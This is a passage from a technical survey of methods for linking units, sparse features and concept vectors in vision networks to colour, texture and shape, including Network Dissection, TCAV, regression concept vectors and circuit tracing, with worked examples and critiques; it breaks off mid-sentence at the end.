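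For a single neuron, the index has the same weakness as a label match. One deep neuron in VGG-M responds to ladybirds. Because ladybirds are mostly red, its average patch would be reddish even if the neuron depended only on the spots. The index could also miss a neuron that does depend on colour, since one that responds to vivid colours of any hue could have a greyish average patch and a low index. Rafegas and colleagues left similar indexes for texture and shape to future work.

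### Different photographs, different labels

The choice of probe dataset can change which concept a neuron is matched to. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, applied Network Dissection to the same scene classifier with two of Broden's source collections, ADE20K and Pascal. They labelled 123 neurons with each collection, and 60 of them got very different labels. Neuron 239 was labelled a pool-table detector with ADE20K (IoU 0.069) and a horse detector with Pascal (IoU 0.171). Neuron 384 matched "washer" in one collection and "bicycle" in the other.

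Ramaswamy and colleagues considered whether such neurons might respond to several unrelated things, but found that a neuron's score for the label from the other dataset was usually below the 0.04 cut-off. Some may respond to a property that neither dataset has a label for. For example, washing machines and bicycles both have large circles, although nobody tested whether that explains neuron 384.

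The two collections had labels for objects and parts, so the experiment didn't measure how stable colour and texture labels are. Colour names should transfer more easily, since a program can assign them to any photograph. But collections still differ in which things are red and in the share of pixels each colour covers, which changes the highest score that colour can get.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training images. For the foot prototype, that would mean using photographs of birds rather than kitchens and streets. They also recommend leaving out concepts that are harder to learn than the classes they explain, because a network is unlikely to recognise a class by first recognising something harder. This would exclude many concepts. In a widely used set of bird photographs, the median attribute scored 2.3% and the median species 65.9%, on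 a scale where higher means easier to learn. Inconsistent annotation may explain some of that gap, but it would also make the attributes less useful for naming units. As Ramaswamy and colleagues point out, there are few suitable datasets, so their advice is hard to follow.

### Names from language models

Newer methods try to avoid relying on a fixed list of labels. In *ConceptScope*, Choi and Lim (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions. For each feature, they collected the images that activated it most, marked the active regions and had the language model GPT-4o write a short description. A description can mention a shape or an unusual pattern as easily as an object. But it is based on example images, so any ambiguity in them carries over to the description.

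To check the features themselves, Choi and Lim used datasets with known labels. For each label they picked the feature that matched it best on training images, then measured on new images how well this feature predicted the label. Their measure, F1, combines *precision*, the share of images with the feature that have the label, and *recall*, the share of images with the label that have the feature:

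$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

When F1 and IoU are calculated for the same two areas, F1 equals 2 × IoU/(1 + IoU), so Network Dissection's IoU cut-off of 0.04 corresponds to an F1 of only 0.08.

The features reached an average F1 of 0.83 on objects but 0.57 on textures. Captioning the images with a vision-language model and checking whether the caption implied the label did worse, scoring at most 0.40 on textures. Captions tended to be too general, with "pattern" in place of "dotted pattern". Choi and Lim attribute the features' weakness on textures to CLIP, and suggest training on a model adapted to the domain. The features were selected using labels, so their scores don't show whether GPT-4o's descriptions are right.

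*Sparse CLIP* (2026) names features without a language model. Its features respond to both words and images, and it names each one after the words that activate it most, from a vocabulary of 98,619. It named one feature as a mixture of "dog rose" and "rose hips". This name identifies a plant but does not show whether the feature depends on the plant's colours or its forms.

*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) tests a neuron's description by giving it to an image generator and comparing the neuron's activations on the generated pictures with those on ordinary photographs. The score is the probability that a random generated picture activates the neuron more than a random photograph, so 0.5 is no better than chance. For output neurons, whose classes are known, the correct class name scored 0.98 or more and random names scored just under 0.5.

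On inner layers, two of the naming methods scored between 0.73 and 0.96. A third, MILAN, which writes free descriptions, scored between 0.44 and 0.65 and often produced phrases such as "white areas" or "similar patterns". Kopf and colleagues note that image generators have trouble with abstract requests like "white objects", so some of those descriptions may deserve higher scores. The descriptions affected are the ones that name a colour or a texture. All the methods also did worse in earlier layers, where colour and texture descriptions are most needed.

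### Checking sparse features against annotations

Klotz and colleagues matched sparse features to 312 attributes of birds, many of which name the colour, pattern or shape of a particular body part. A feature is "on" in an image if its activation is above zero. The simplest rule matches each attribute to the feature with the highest F1. Klotz and colleagues also matched attributes to small groups of features, because an autoencoder may divide an attribute among several.

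Suppose birds 1 to 4 have striped bellies. Feature A is on for birds 1 and 2, and feature B is on for birds 3, 4 and 5. Alone, A has an F1 of 0.67 and B has an F1 of 0.57. If the two are grouped, and the group counts as on whenever either feature is on, it covers birds 1 to 5, with a precision of 0.8, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.89. The procedure picks the best feature first, then adds the one that best covers the remaining birds, and stops when the score no longer improves. Groups of up to three features consistently did better than single features.

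Different attributes can share a feature. The groups for "yellow head", "yellow crown" and "yellow throat" might all include a feature for yellow, which would link that feature directly to a colour. But a group is on when any of its features is on, whereas a yellow crown has to be both yellow and a crown. A group made of a general yellow feature and a general crown feature would also be on for a yellow throat or a black crown. The procedure is therefore better at collecting variants of an attribute than at separating its colour from its location.

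A longer list of features is also more likely to contain a good match by chance. Klotz and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size. After this correction, all the trained autoencoders scored well below classifiers trained directly on the image model's output to detect each attribute. The output therefore contains more information about the attributes than single features or small groups of features reveal.

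Klotz and colleagues also tested the matched features with their edited-picture test, which used 2,933 pairs of bird pictures. Untrained autoencoders scored close to zero, as they should, while some older measures of interpretability hardly distinguished them from trained ones. The researchers estimate that about 10% of the pairs that passed an automatic check contain a faulty edit.

Missing and noisy annotations limit both tests. Klotz and colleagues suspect that some features without a match respond to low-level properties or backgrounds that nobody annotated. These could include a feature for a particular curve or grain, which would count as unexplained in the tests.

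### Where a feature fires and what makes it fire

All methods that compare areas assume that a unit fires at the location of whatever it responds to. This can be false in a vision transformer, because self-attention carries information across the whole image. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe a feature they call "Despair". In one picture it was most active on a patch of bare floor, but a heap of spilled pills elsewhere drove it, and it fired only if there was also a frowning face. A method based on overlap would have compared the feature with the colour and texture of the floor.

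Han and colleagues inspected 100 features in each layer of a CLIP model, judging by eye whether each feature's active patches fit the evidence behind it. Mismatches were rare in early layers and most common in layer 22, where they affected about 14% of features. The researchers describe these judgements as subjective.

Their remedy is *attribution*, which works backwards from the feature's activation through the network to estimate how much each patch of the image contributed. To test it, they started with a blank picture and put patches back in order of estimated importance. The activation recovered faster than when they put back the most active patches first. Attribution helped slightly even for features that fire in the right place. The method requires an extra backward pass through the network for each feature, and the test uses an unusual input, a few patches on a blank picture.

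Attribution corrects the location but not the label. The patches it highlights contain the pills' whiteness, their round outlines and the speckled pattern they make on the floor, so it can't show which of these the label should name.

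## Comparing concept directions with measured image properties

A colour or texture that matches no single unit may still have its own direction in a layer, as the experiment with rotated activations in AlexNet suggests. Researchers find such directions from example images or from measurements of texture and form. They then compare the directions with the network's classes, or test how the class scores change along them.

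### Fitting a direction to stripes

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV. To get a concept vector for stripes, a user trains a linear classifier to separate one layer's activations for photographs of striped things from those for random photographs. A convolutional layer has one activation for every channel at every position, and the method joins these into a single list. The classifier's weights define a flat boundary in activation space, and the concept vector is perpendicular to this boundary, pointing towards the striped side.

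The classifier's accuracy on new images shows whether the layer contains information about the concept. In GoogLeNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, colour classifiers were accurate at every layer, while object classifiers improved in later layers.

The vector depends on both the striped images and the random photographs they are compared with. If the stripes are always on the left, the vector may represent stripes on the left, because the list of activations preserves position. A vector that separates close-ups of striped cloth from random photographs may partly represent "close-up of a surface". Kim and colleagues therefore also fit relative vectors, for example by separating striped images from dotted and meshed ones.

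In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) tried two kinds of negative images on a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. With random images as negatives, the classifiers for medical concepts were right only 50–65% of the time. With images that lacked the relevant structure, accuracy rose to 60–75%, but the vector for regular blood vessels was now most similar to the one for irregular blood vessels. The researchers suspect this happened because both classifiers had the same negative images. They concluded that neither set of vectors could give meaningful TCAV scores for these concepts.

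### From a direction to a TCAV score

Let $a$ be an image's activations in the chosen layer, $h_k(a)$ the score that the rest of the network computes for class $k$, and $v$ the concept vector, scaled to length 1. The sensitivity of the class score to the concept is the directional derivative

$$S = \lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\frac{h_k(a+\epsilon v)-h_k(a)}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_k(a)\cdot v.$$

The gradient $\nabla h_k(a)$ gives the rate at which the class score rises with each activation. Suppose a layer has two activations and the vector for stripes is (0.6, 0.8). If the gradient of the zebra score for one photograph is (2, −1), the sensitivity is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step towards stripes raises the zebra score. For another photograph with a gradient of (1, −1), the sensitivity is −0.2. If the sensitivity is positive for 80 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8.

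The TCAV score counts only the sign of each effect, so it would also be 0.8 if stripes barely raised the class score for those 80 photographs. Nicolson and colleagues point out that in the extreme case where the computation from a layer to the class score is linear, the gradient is the same for every image, so the TCAV score is always 0 or 1.

A direction fitted to meaningless images also gets a score, so Kim and colleagues refit each concept vector, typically 500 times, with different random images. They then use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. In GoogLeNet, red scored as important for fire engines and stripes for zebras. Dots also had a high score for zebras at one layer, but the test filtered this result out.

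The TCAV paper also reports a test on networks whose behaviour the researchers could check. They trained four networks on captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, varying how often the captions were wrong, then measured accuracy on pictures without captions. If a network still recognised cabs, it had been using the picture. TCAV scores for the picture and the caption closely followed these results. But a caption and a cab occupy different parts of an image, which makes them easier to tell apart than the colour and texture of one surface.

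### False alarms and real changes in contrast

In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) looked for false positives by testing colours for aprons and textures for great white sharks, pairs that seemed unrelated. They found a significant TCAV effect in every layer they tested. These effects may be real, since a network might use colour to recognise aprons, but a test that always comes out positive can't distinguish the concepts a network uses from those it doesn't.

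Their own method replaces the derivative with a fixed-length step along the vector and measures how the predicted probability changes. It also replaces the t-test with a permutation test, which shuffles the labels of the concept images, refits the vector many times and checks how often a shuffled vector has an equally strong effect. For sharks, the permutation test alone reduced the share of significant results from 100% to 60%, and the fixed step alone reduced it to 93%. Together they reduced it to 13%, and to zero after correcting for testing many combinations.

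Pfau and colleagues also compared both methods with the effect of real changes to images. They trained a network on lymph-node images in which cancerous tissue had extra contrast, then changed each image's contrast by 3% and recorded how the prediction changed. For each pair of images, they checked whether each method identified the one with the larger effect. At one layer, the fixed step was right for 92% of pairs and TCAV's derivative for 45%, slightly worse than guessing. At three other layers, the derivative was right for 68–70% of pairs, which is better than guessing but still worse than the fixed step. This test is harder than the task TCAV was made for, because Kim and colleagues designed it to describe whole classes.

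Texture was harder for both methods. On pictures of clothes with artificial surface patterns, the fixed step ordered 64% of pairs correctly and the derivative 53%. One likely reason is that changing the texture moved the activations of different images in different directions. Pfau and colleagues estimated how well a single direction could reproduce such movements, and found 24–44% for texture and 37–84% for contrast, depending on the layer.

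### Comparing class vectors with texture vectors

One can also give the class its own vector and measure the angle between it and the vector for a texture. Gu and Tresp (2020), in *Semantics for Global and Local Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks*, did this in a late layer of VGG-16. They turn each image's activations into a pattern of ones and zeros, with a one wherever a unit is active. They then scale each pattern to length 1, add up the patterns of all images that show a concept, and scale the sum to length 1. The result is the concept's *semantic vector*. The similarity between two vectors $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

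$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

Suppose a layer has four units. Striped images activate units 1 and 2, dotted images units 2 and 3, and zebras units 1, 2 and 4. The zebra vector has a similarity of 0.82 to stripes and 0.41 to dots. The similarity to dots comes entirely from unit 2, which all three kinds of image activate. Because the vectors contain no negative numbers, the similarity can never be negative, so the method cannot show that a texture counts against a class.

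Gu and Tresp computed vectors for 47 textures, 10 materials, 11 colours and the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Of the textures they compared with zebras, stripes had the most similar vector. They describe this similarity as the importance of stripes to zebras, but it is only evidence of association, because the later layers may not use the units that zebras and striped cloth both activate.

Gu and Tresp also described single images by their closest texture and material. A stone wall came out as cracked and made of stone, and a bath towel as knitted and made of fabric. A dalmatian was correctly labelled "freckled", but its material was "plastic". A streetcar was made of "metal", but its texture was "porous". Gu and Tresp mark "plastic" and "porous" as inappropriate here, because none of the ten materials fits a dog and none of the 47 textures fits a whole streetcar. The procedure always returns the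 closest label, however poor the match. A minimum similarity, like Network Dissection's cut-off, would let it return no label.

The colour vectors failed altogether, as the images closest to them didn't show the colours. Gu and Tresp conclude that colour isn't essential in deep layers, and add that VGG-16 and AlexNet lost little accuracy on grey versions of the test images. However, Rafegas and colleagues found that VGG-M's error rate almost doubled on grey images. The method may be partly responsible for the failure. A pattern of ones and zeros leaves out how strongly each unit responds, and colour might affect the strength of a response more than whether there is one. Kim and colleagues' classifiers use this strength, and they could detect colours throughout GoogLeNet.

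### Directions for continuous measurements

Stripes are either present or absent in these methods, but many properties of a surface are a matter of degree. *Regression concept vectors*, which Graziani and colleagues introduced, are directions along which a measured quantity increases. Let $c_j$ be the measurement for image patch $j$, such as the average contrast inside its cell nuclei, and $\Phi(x_j)$ the patch's activations in one layer. The vector comes from a least-squares fit to $K$ patches:

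$$v = \arg\min_w \sum_{j=1}^{K}\bigl(c_j - w\cdot\Phi(x_j)\bigr)^2.$$

$R^2$ measures the quality of the fit as the share of the variation in the measurements that the fitted values account for. It is 1 if they match the measurements exactly. A layer often has many more activations than there are patches, in which case a vector can fit even random measurements perfectly. A high $R^2$ is therefore convincing only on patches not used in the fit.

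If $f(x_i)$ is the predicted probability that patch $i$ contains a tumour, the sensitivity to the measured quantity is again a directional derivative:

$$S_i = \frac{\partial f(x_i)}{\partial \Phi(x_i)}\cdot v.$$

A positive value means that a small step towards higher contrast makes the network more confident that there is a tumour. Graziani and colleagues combine the sensitivities of all test patches into a *bidirectional relevance* score,

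$$Br = R^2 \times \frac{\hat\mu}{\hat\sigma},$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the mean of the sensitivities and $\hat\sigma$ their standard deviation. They then divide the scores of all properties by the largest absolute value. For example, if one property has an $R^2$ of 0.5, a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.05, its score is 0.2. Another with an $R^2$ of 0.8, a mean of −0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.06 scores −0.4. Division by 0.4 turns these scores into 0.5 and −1.

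Some property always has a *Br* score of 1 or −1, even if every effect is weak. Graziani and colleagues proposed the score partly because TCAV doesn't account for the size of the sensitivities. But doubling all of a property's sensitivities doubles both their mean and their standard deviation, which leaves *Br* unchanged. A tiny effect that is consistent across patches can therefore outrank a large, variable one.

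### Contrast and correlation in cell nuclei

Graziani and colleagues applied the method to a ResNet-101 they had trained on more than 40,000 patches of lymph-node tissue to detect breast cancer. The network classified about 92% of new patches correctly. They fitted the vectors on 300 patches of breast tissue in which annotators had outlined the nuclei. For each patch, they averaged six measurements over the nuclei. Three were Haralick's texture measures (contrast, correlation and angular second moment). The others were area, eccentricity (how elongated a nucleus is) and the Euler number (the number of separate pieces minus the number of holes). They then computed sensitivities on 300 patches from the cancer dataset.

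Higher contrast moved predictions towards "tumour", with a TCAV score of 0.75 and a *Br* of 0.25. Higher correlation, meaning neighbouring pixels are more alike, moved them strongly away, with a TCAV score of 0.1 and a *Br* of −1. These results are not independent, because higher correlation always means lower contrast at a given variance.

The results fit a grading system in which pathologists treat unusually dark nuclei as a sign of abnormality. They also raise the possibility that the network responds to darkness rather than grain. If darker nuclei in the 300 patches also tended to have higher contrast, the fitted direction would combine darkness and contrast.

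The results for the Euler number show why the fit matters. Its $R^2$ varied widely between repetitions and averaged about zero, which suggests that the fitted vectors were random directions. The measurement may have varied too little, since any nucleus in one piece without holes has an Euler number of 1. A t-test on the TCAV scores still gave a p-value of 0.01, the study's threshold for significance. The same test on the *Br* scores gave 1.0, because multiplying by an $R^2$ near zero greatly reduces the score.

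### Red triangles

Anyone who interprets a vector as "red" assumes that it doesn't also represent something else. Nicolson and colleagues tested this with *Elements*, a synthetic dataset in which each picture contains four small objects with a chosen colour, shape and surface pattern. The version they used for this test has three colours, four shapes and three patterns. They trained a separate network on each of three variants:

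- E1: every combination is equally common.
- E2: only triangles may be red, but triangles may also be green or blue.
- E3: all red objects are triangles and all triangles are red.

In E1, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity. In E2 they had a small positive similarity, and in E3 they were almost as similar as two vectors for the same concept.

This affected the TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles", which depends only on pattern and shape. In E1, only stripes and triangles scored high across several layers. In E2, red did as well. Yet the E2 network made no mistakes on the 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, so Nicolson and colleagues think it unlikely that the network used redness. Perfect accuracy doesn't rule this out, because redness could raise the network's score for the class without changing its answer. But the overlap between the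 vectors for red and triangle is enough to explain red's high TCAV score, because a step towards "red" is also a step towards "triangle".

The images used to fit the vectors probably contributed to the overlap. The examples of a concept contained only combinations that occur in the dataset, so in E2 every example of "red" was a picture of four red triangles. The negative examples were random pictures with all kinds of shapes. Even if a network had completely separate directions for colour and shape, a classifier could use both to tell these sets apart.

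The vectors for different colours also tended to point away from each other, so "red" partly meant "not green" and "not blue". This may be partly because each colour was compared with a mixture of all colours. If three colours are equally common and equally different from each other, the directions from their average to each colour have pairwise similarities of −0.5. With six colours, the similarities are −0.2. Nicolson and colleagues did find weaker negative similarities in a version of the dataset with six colours.

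### Thirty-six coloured shapes

Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, found a much cleaner separation in the vision-language models Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2.5 and Gemma 3. They drew each of the 36 combinations of six colours and six shapes alone on a white background in 81 positions. For each combination, they averaged the activations that the image-processing part passes to the language model, subtracted the overall average and scaled the result to length 1.

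If colour and shape have separate directions, the vector for a red square should be the sum of a red part and a square part. Changing a red square to green should then change the activations in the same way as changing a red circle to green. In an idealised case, the two parts are equally strong and at right angles, and the values of each are evenly spaced. Two objects that share only a colour or only a shape then have a similarity of 0.4, and two that share neither have a similarity of −0.2.

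In the models, objects that shared a colour or shape had more similar vectors than objects that shared neither, and it made little difference which colour or shape they shared. In Gemma, the similarities for pairs with the same colour, pairs with the same shape and pairs with neither in common formed three groups that didn't overlap. Savietto and colleagues found the same structure with vectors from trained classifiers. In one variant, however, they kept only the ten main dimensions, the number that a sum of six colours and six shapes allows, which favours this structure.

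They also tested whether the directions affect the models' answers. To turn colour *A* into colour *B*, they changed each activation vector *h* to

$$h' = h - (h\cdot v_A)\,v_A + (h\cdot v_A)\,v_B,$$

which removes the part of *h* that lies along *A* and adds the same amount along *B*. They did this 300 times on 60 photographs of everyday objects and asked each model for the object's colour. The answer changed to the new colour in 85% of cases for Qwen, 88% for InternVL and 96% for Gemma, although the vectors came from drawings with a single shade per colour.

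Shape transferred less well to photographs. When Savietto and colleagues used the averaged vectors to try to change the models' answers to questions about shapes in photographs, they succeeded in 20% of cases for Qwen, 1% for InternVL and 26% for Gemma. They suggest this is because a drawn square is too unlike the varied square objects in photographs. The clean separation therefore applies to simple drawings, and only the colour directions clearly carried over to photographs.

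Vectors from trained classifiers did much worse at changing colours, succeeding in only 4% of cases for Qwen and Gemma and 61% for InternVL, even though the classifiers were at least 99% accurate on new drawings. The comparison isn't exact, because the classifiers were trained on drawings with several objects. But there is also a general reason why an accurate classifier's weights may not work well for changing a concept. Suppose one activation equals redness plus brightness and another equals brightness alone. Subtracting the second from the first gives redness exactly, so the classifier's weights are (1, −1). Making the object redder at the same brightness changes only the first activation, so the direction for redness is (1, 0). A step along (1, −1) would also lower the brightness signal. TCAV uses classifier weights as its directions, so the same problem can affect its scores.

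Even colour takes more than one direction to represent in these models. Savietto and colleagues computed vectors for 100 hues and found that they form a bent loop, with the hues that people call green bunched together. A single regression vector would fit hue poorly, because 1° and 359° are nearly the same red but far apart as numbers. Fitting the sine and cosine of the hue separately would avoid this problem.

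### Why colour and shape separate in one network and not another

The two studies used different images to find the vectors. Savietto and colleagues showed every colour on every shape equally often, so shape averages out when red is compared with the other colours. In E2, the examples of "red" also differed from the random images in shape. Vectors found from such examples would overlap even in a network that represents colour and shape separately.

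In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025), Uselis, Dittadi and Oh trained networks to name two properties of an object, such as its colour and shape, and varied the share of possible combinations that appeared in training. They then measured how well adding one vector for each property reproduced the networks' activations.

| Combinations in training | Classifiers trained on the activations | Accuracy on unseen combinations | Structure |
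|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | Under 80% correct | About chance | Properties mixed |
| 25–75% | About 100% correct | 60–80% | Separate directions begin to form |
| Over 75% | About 100% correct | Over 90% on most datasets | Sum explains over 80% of the variance, directions nearly at right angles |

A layer can therefore contain full information about colour and shape long before each has its own direction. Even with up to four times as many pictures of the same combinations, accuracy was 60–80% lower on unseen combinations than on familiar ones.

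The Elements results fit this account, although the networks had a different task. E2 allows nine of the twelve combinations of colour and shape, but only one of the four that include red. The three vision-language models learned from much larger and more varied collections, which probably show the basic colours on most simple shapes. But even in a collection of 400 million captioned images, Uselis and colleagues found that most noun-adjective pairs they tabulated never occurred. In their tests, the image models CLIP and DINOv2 also separated properties only partly. CLIP did better on colour and DINOv2 on shape.

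In a later paper, *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026), Uselis, Dittadi and Oh proved that separate directions at right angles are necessary under certain conditions. The main condition is that linear classifiers trained on a limited set of combinations recognise all the others, and another is that classifiers trained on different sets give identical probabilities, which the researchers call an idealisation. The proof explains why a network that handles new combinations well should have this structure, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular network does.

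For E2, comparing red triangles with green and blue triangles could remove the influence of shape from the fit, because the shape stays constant and the classifier has to use colour. E3 contains no such pairs. One could draw a green triangle and show it to the E3 network, but training did not require the network to distinguish "red" from "triangle", so its response might not reveal a separate direction for either.

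## Tracing concepts to colours, edges and textures in earlier layers

A concept vector belongs to a single layer, so it doesn't show how the network arrived at the concept. But each layer computes its activations from those of earlier layers. A late unit that responds to red webbed feet may therefore depend on earlier units that respond to red, curved edges or wrinkled surfaces. If researchers can follow the connections back to such units, they may be able to link the late concept to colour, texture or shape without labels or altered images.

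### From weights to contributions

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh et al., 2020) measures how much each input contributes to a unit by multiplying the input's activation by its weight. Suppose a unit for red feet has a weight of 0.5 for a red unit, 1 for a curve unit and −2 for a green unit. If these units have activations of 3, 2 and 0 in one photograph, they contribute 1.5, 2 and 0, for a total of 3.5. If grass raises the green unit's activation to 1, the total drops to 1.5. Because activations vary between photographs while the weights stay fixed, even the input with the largest weight can contribute nothing in a particular image.

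In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) call a set of units and the weights between them a *circuit*, and propose that people can understand both the units and the weights. One of their examples is a car unit with positive weights for windows in the upper part of its receptive field and for wheels in the lower part. They describe their general claims about circuits as speculative.

### A boundary detector and its inputs

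The car unit is part of InceptionV1, another name for GoogLeNet. In a companion article, *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (2020), the same group sorts the 1,056 units of the network's first five layers into families. These are some of them, arranged by the aspect they fit best:

| Layer | Colour | Texture | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Colour contrast | | Edges at a particular angle |
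| 2 | Colour contrast, less tied to position | Coarse patterns | Edges, less tied to position |
| 3 | Colour contrast, a colour surrounded by another | Hatching, fine and coarse patterns | Lines, corners, tiny curves |
| 4 | Absence of colour | Fine pattern beside a smooth area, early forms of fur | Curves, small circles, triangles |
| 5 | A colour surrounded by another | Fur that parts in one direction | Object boundaries, spirals, small heads |

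*High-low frequency detectors* are the fourth-layer units that respond to a fine pattern beside a smooth area, such as a hummingbird's sharp head feathers against a blurred background. In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) traced these units' connections to both earlier and later layers.

Tracing the weights backwards, they found that most of the strong ones came from two groups of third-layer units, one for fine patterns and one for coarse patterns. When they checked this with artificial patterns of different spacings and angles, the groups' responses depended on the spacing and hardly at all on the angle. In each high-low frequency detector, one group lowers the activation where the other raises it.

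These detectors mainly feed the boundary detectors in the fifth layer. One boundary detector, unit 345, responds to vertical boundaries between objects. It gets strong positive input from high-low frequency detectors, edge detectors, colour-contrast detectors and units that detect the ends of lines. Unit 345 is a shape unit because it detects part of an object's outline, but some of its evidence comes from texture and colour.

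A connection from a colour unit doesn't always mean that a particular colour matters. According to the overview, boundary detectors respond to a change of colour or pattern largely regardless of its direction. Colour contrast can help such a unit find the outline of a red foot on green grass, and could also help it find a green foot on red soil. The unit's connections to colour-contrast units therefore don't mean that it responds to redness.

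Multiplying the weights along each path and adding up the results can give a badly wrong estimate of the influence of a unit two layers back, because it ignores the step that sets negative values to zero. Suppose one high-low frequency detector computes max(0, *L* − *R*) and another computes max(0, *R* − *L*), where *L* and *R* are the amounts of fine pattern on the left and right. A boundary unit that adds the two has an activation of |*L* − *R*|, which depends entirely on the fine pattern. Without the step that sets negative values to zero, the sum becomes (*L* − *R*) + (*R* − *L*) = 0, and the fine pattern seems to have no influence.

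Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, found this cancellation in unit 345. One remedy they suggest is to compute the influence for particular images. They also note that units have a long tail of small weights whose combined importance is unknown.

### Early units that mix aspects

Tracing a concept back to an early unit is most useful if that unit responds to a single aspect. *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) gives a reason to doubt that early units do. A first-layer unit adds up weighted red, green and blue values, so it will probably learn to detect edges between certain colours instead of edges in general.

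Suppose a unit subtracts the red value on its right from the red value on its left. If the red foot pixel (200, 60, 40) is to the left of the grass-green pixel (40, 140, 48), the result is 160. If the pixels swap places, the result is −160, which the network sets to zero. A unit that compares grey values gets about 0 in both cases, because the two colours convert to the same grey. The first unit needs both an edge and the right colours, so it is partly a colour unit and partly a shape unit. Harris, Mihai and Hare (2019), in *Spatial and Colour Opponency in Anatomically Constrained Deep Networks*, found related units, called double-opponent cells, which respond to colour differences between neighbouring areas.

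Texture units can also respond to colour. In InceptionV1, the group for fine patterns seems to respond slightly to bright green and magenta, so a path from this group to a later concept could carry a little information about colour.

Curve detectors come closer to responding to shape alone. Cammarata and colleagues drew artificial curves, some of which raised a unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. The colour and brightness of the curves made little difference. But when the researchers generated images to activate the units as strongly as possible, the two sides of the curve had contrasting hues, so a change of colour at the edge does help.

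In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata and colleagues worked out from the weights how InceptionV1 detects curves, then hand-built a small network that uses the same method. Its units responded much like the originals to curves of various sizes and orientations. This is unusually strong evidence that weights can explain a response to shape, though it covers only one family of units near the start of InceptionV1.

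Later units are harder to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues note that if a unit with five meanings feeds another unit with five meanings, a single weight represents 25 possible connections. After the layer with the car unit, InceptionV1 spreads its response to cars over several units that mainly respond to dogs. A path through one of these "dog" units may therefore carry more information about cars than about dogs.

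### The Visual Concept Connectome

One way around this problem is to connect patterns of activation across many units. Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, do this for one class at a time. The result is a graph whose nodes are concepts in different layers and whose edges are the connections between them. The method has three steps:

1. Take 50 images of the class. In the last selected layer, divide each image into regions with similar activations. Then divide each region again using the activations of the layer before it, and continue to the earliest selected layer.
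2. Cut out the regions, set everything around them to zero, enlarge them and pass them through the network. In each layer, group the regions with similar average activations. Each group is a concept, and its centre is a point in activation space.
3. For each pair of concepts in different layers, calculate how often a small step towards the earlier concept brings the activations closer to the centre of the later one.

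The third step adapts TCAV. Let $v$ be the concept vector of the earlier concept, fitted by separating its regions from random images. Let $a$ be the earlier layer's activations for a region $x$ that belongs to the later concept, $g$ the computation from the earlier layer to the later one, and $q$ the later concept's centre. The sensitivity is

$$S(x) = -\nabla_a \lVert g(a) - q\rVert \cdot v.$$

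The paper omits the minus sign from this formula, but the sign is needed for a positive value to mean movement towards the centre, as the paper describes. The connection's weight is the share of the later concept's regions for which $S(x)$ is positive. Kowal and colleagues repeat the calculation with 20 sets of random images and drop connections whose weight doesn't differ significantly from 0.5.

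The measure uses distance from a centre, so it doesn't directly show whether the earlier concept strengthens the later one. Suppose the later layer has two activations, the centre is (4, 3), and a step towards "brown" raises the first activation. A region at (1, 3) moves closer to the centre, but a region at (5, 3) moves away because its first activation is already above the centre's. Brown could therefore contribute to both regions and still get a weight of only 0.5.

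The supplement to *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* reports average connection weights of 0.41, 0.55, 0.48 and 0.92 for four layers of ResNet-50. Kowal and colleagues explain such increases by noting that many classes share colours and textures, while later concepts are more specific to a class. But the last figure is for connections to the class score, where they use an ordinary TCAV score without a centre, so part of the jump from 0.48 to 0.92 may come from the change of measure.

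### How a tow truck comes together

The paper's main example is a graph for the class "tow truck" that covers all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16. In the first layer, one concept consists of patterns with a particular orientation and another of brown areas. Both feed into a second-layer concept of oriented green and brown patterns. Wheels and patches of asphalt in layer 8 combine into "wheel on the road" in layer 9. The last layer has one concept for the trucks and another for the surroundings, such as roads and trees. Both strongly influence the class score.

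Colour and orientation thus merge as early as the second layer. The graph can still show a path from brown to the truck, but this doesn't prove that brown matters to the truck concept. Brown might move some regions towards the green and brown pattern, but that pattern might affect the next concept only through its orientation. The method can also compare layers that aren't adjacent, so it could calculate the connection from brown to the truck directly. The result would still show an influence only on the tested regions and for a small step.

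People chose the names "brown" and "wheel on the road" by looking at the example regions, so every node has the ambiguity of example images. This ambiguity should be smaller in early layers, where a unit covers only a few pixels, but in later layers it can be as bad as with the foot prototype. The supplement describes a graph for the indigo bunting, a blue bird, in a network trained on bird photographs. Blue is a separate concept in the first two stages, and bird heads, branches and backgrounds combine into birds in the last stage. It is unclear from the description whether the head concept depends on blue.

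Kowal and colleagues tested their concepts by suppressing one in each layer, which reduced accuracy faster than suppressing random directions. They also found that concepts with stronger paths to a class tended to raise the class score more when the network received only their image regions. These tests support the concepts and the paths as a whole, but they don't test whether any particular connection, such as the one from brown, is real.

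For vision transformers, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) does include a test of connections. It links sparse-autoencoder features in neighbouring layers and estimates the importance of a link from feature *u* to feature *d* as

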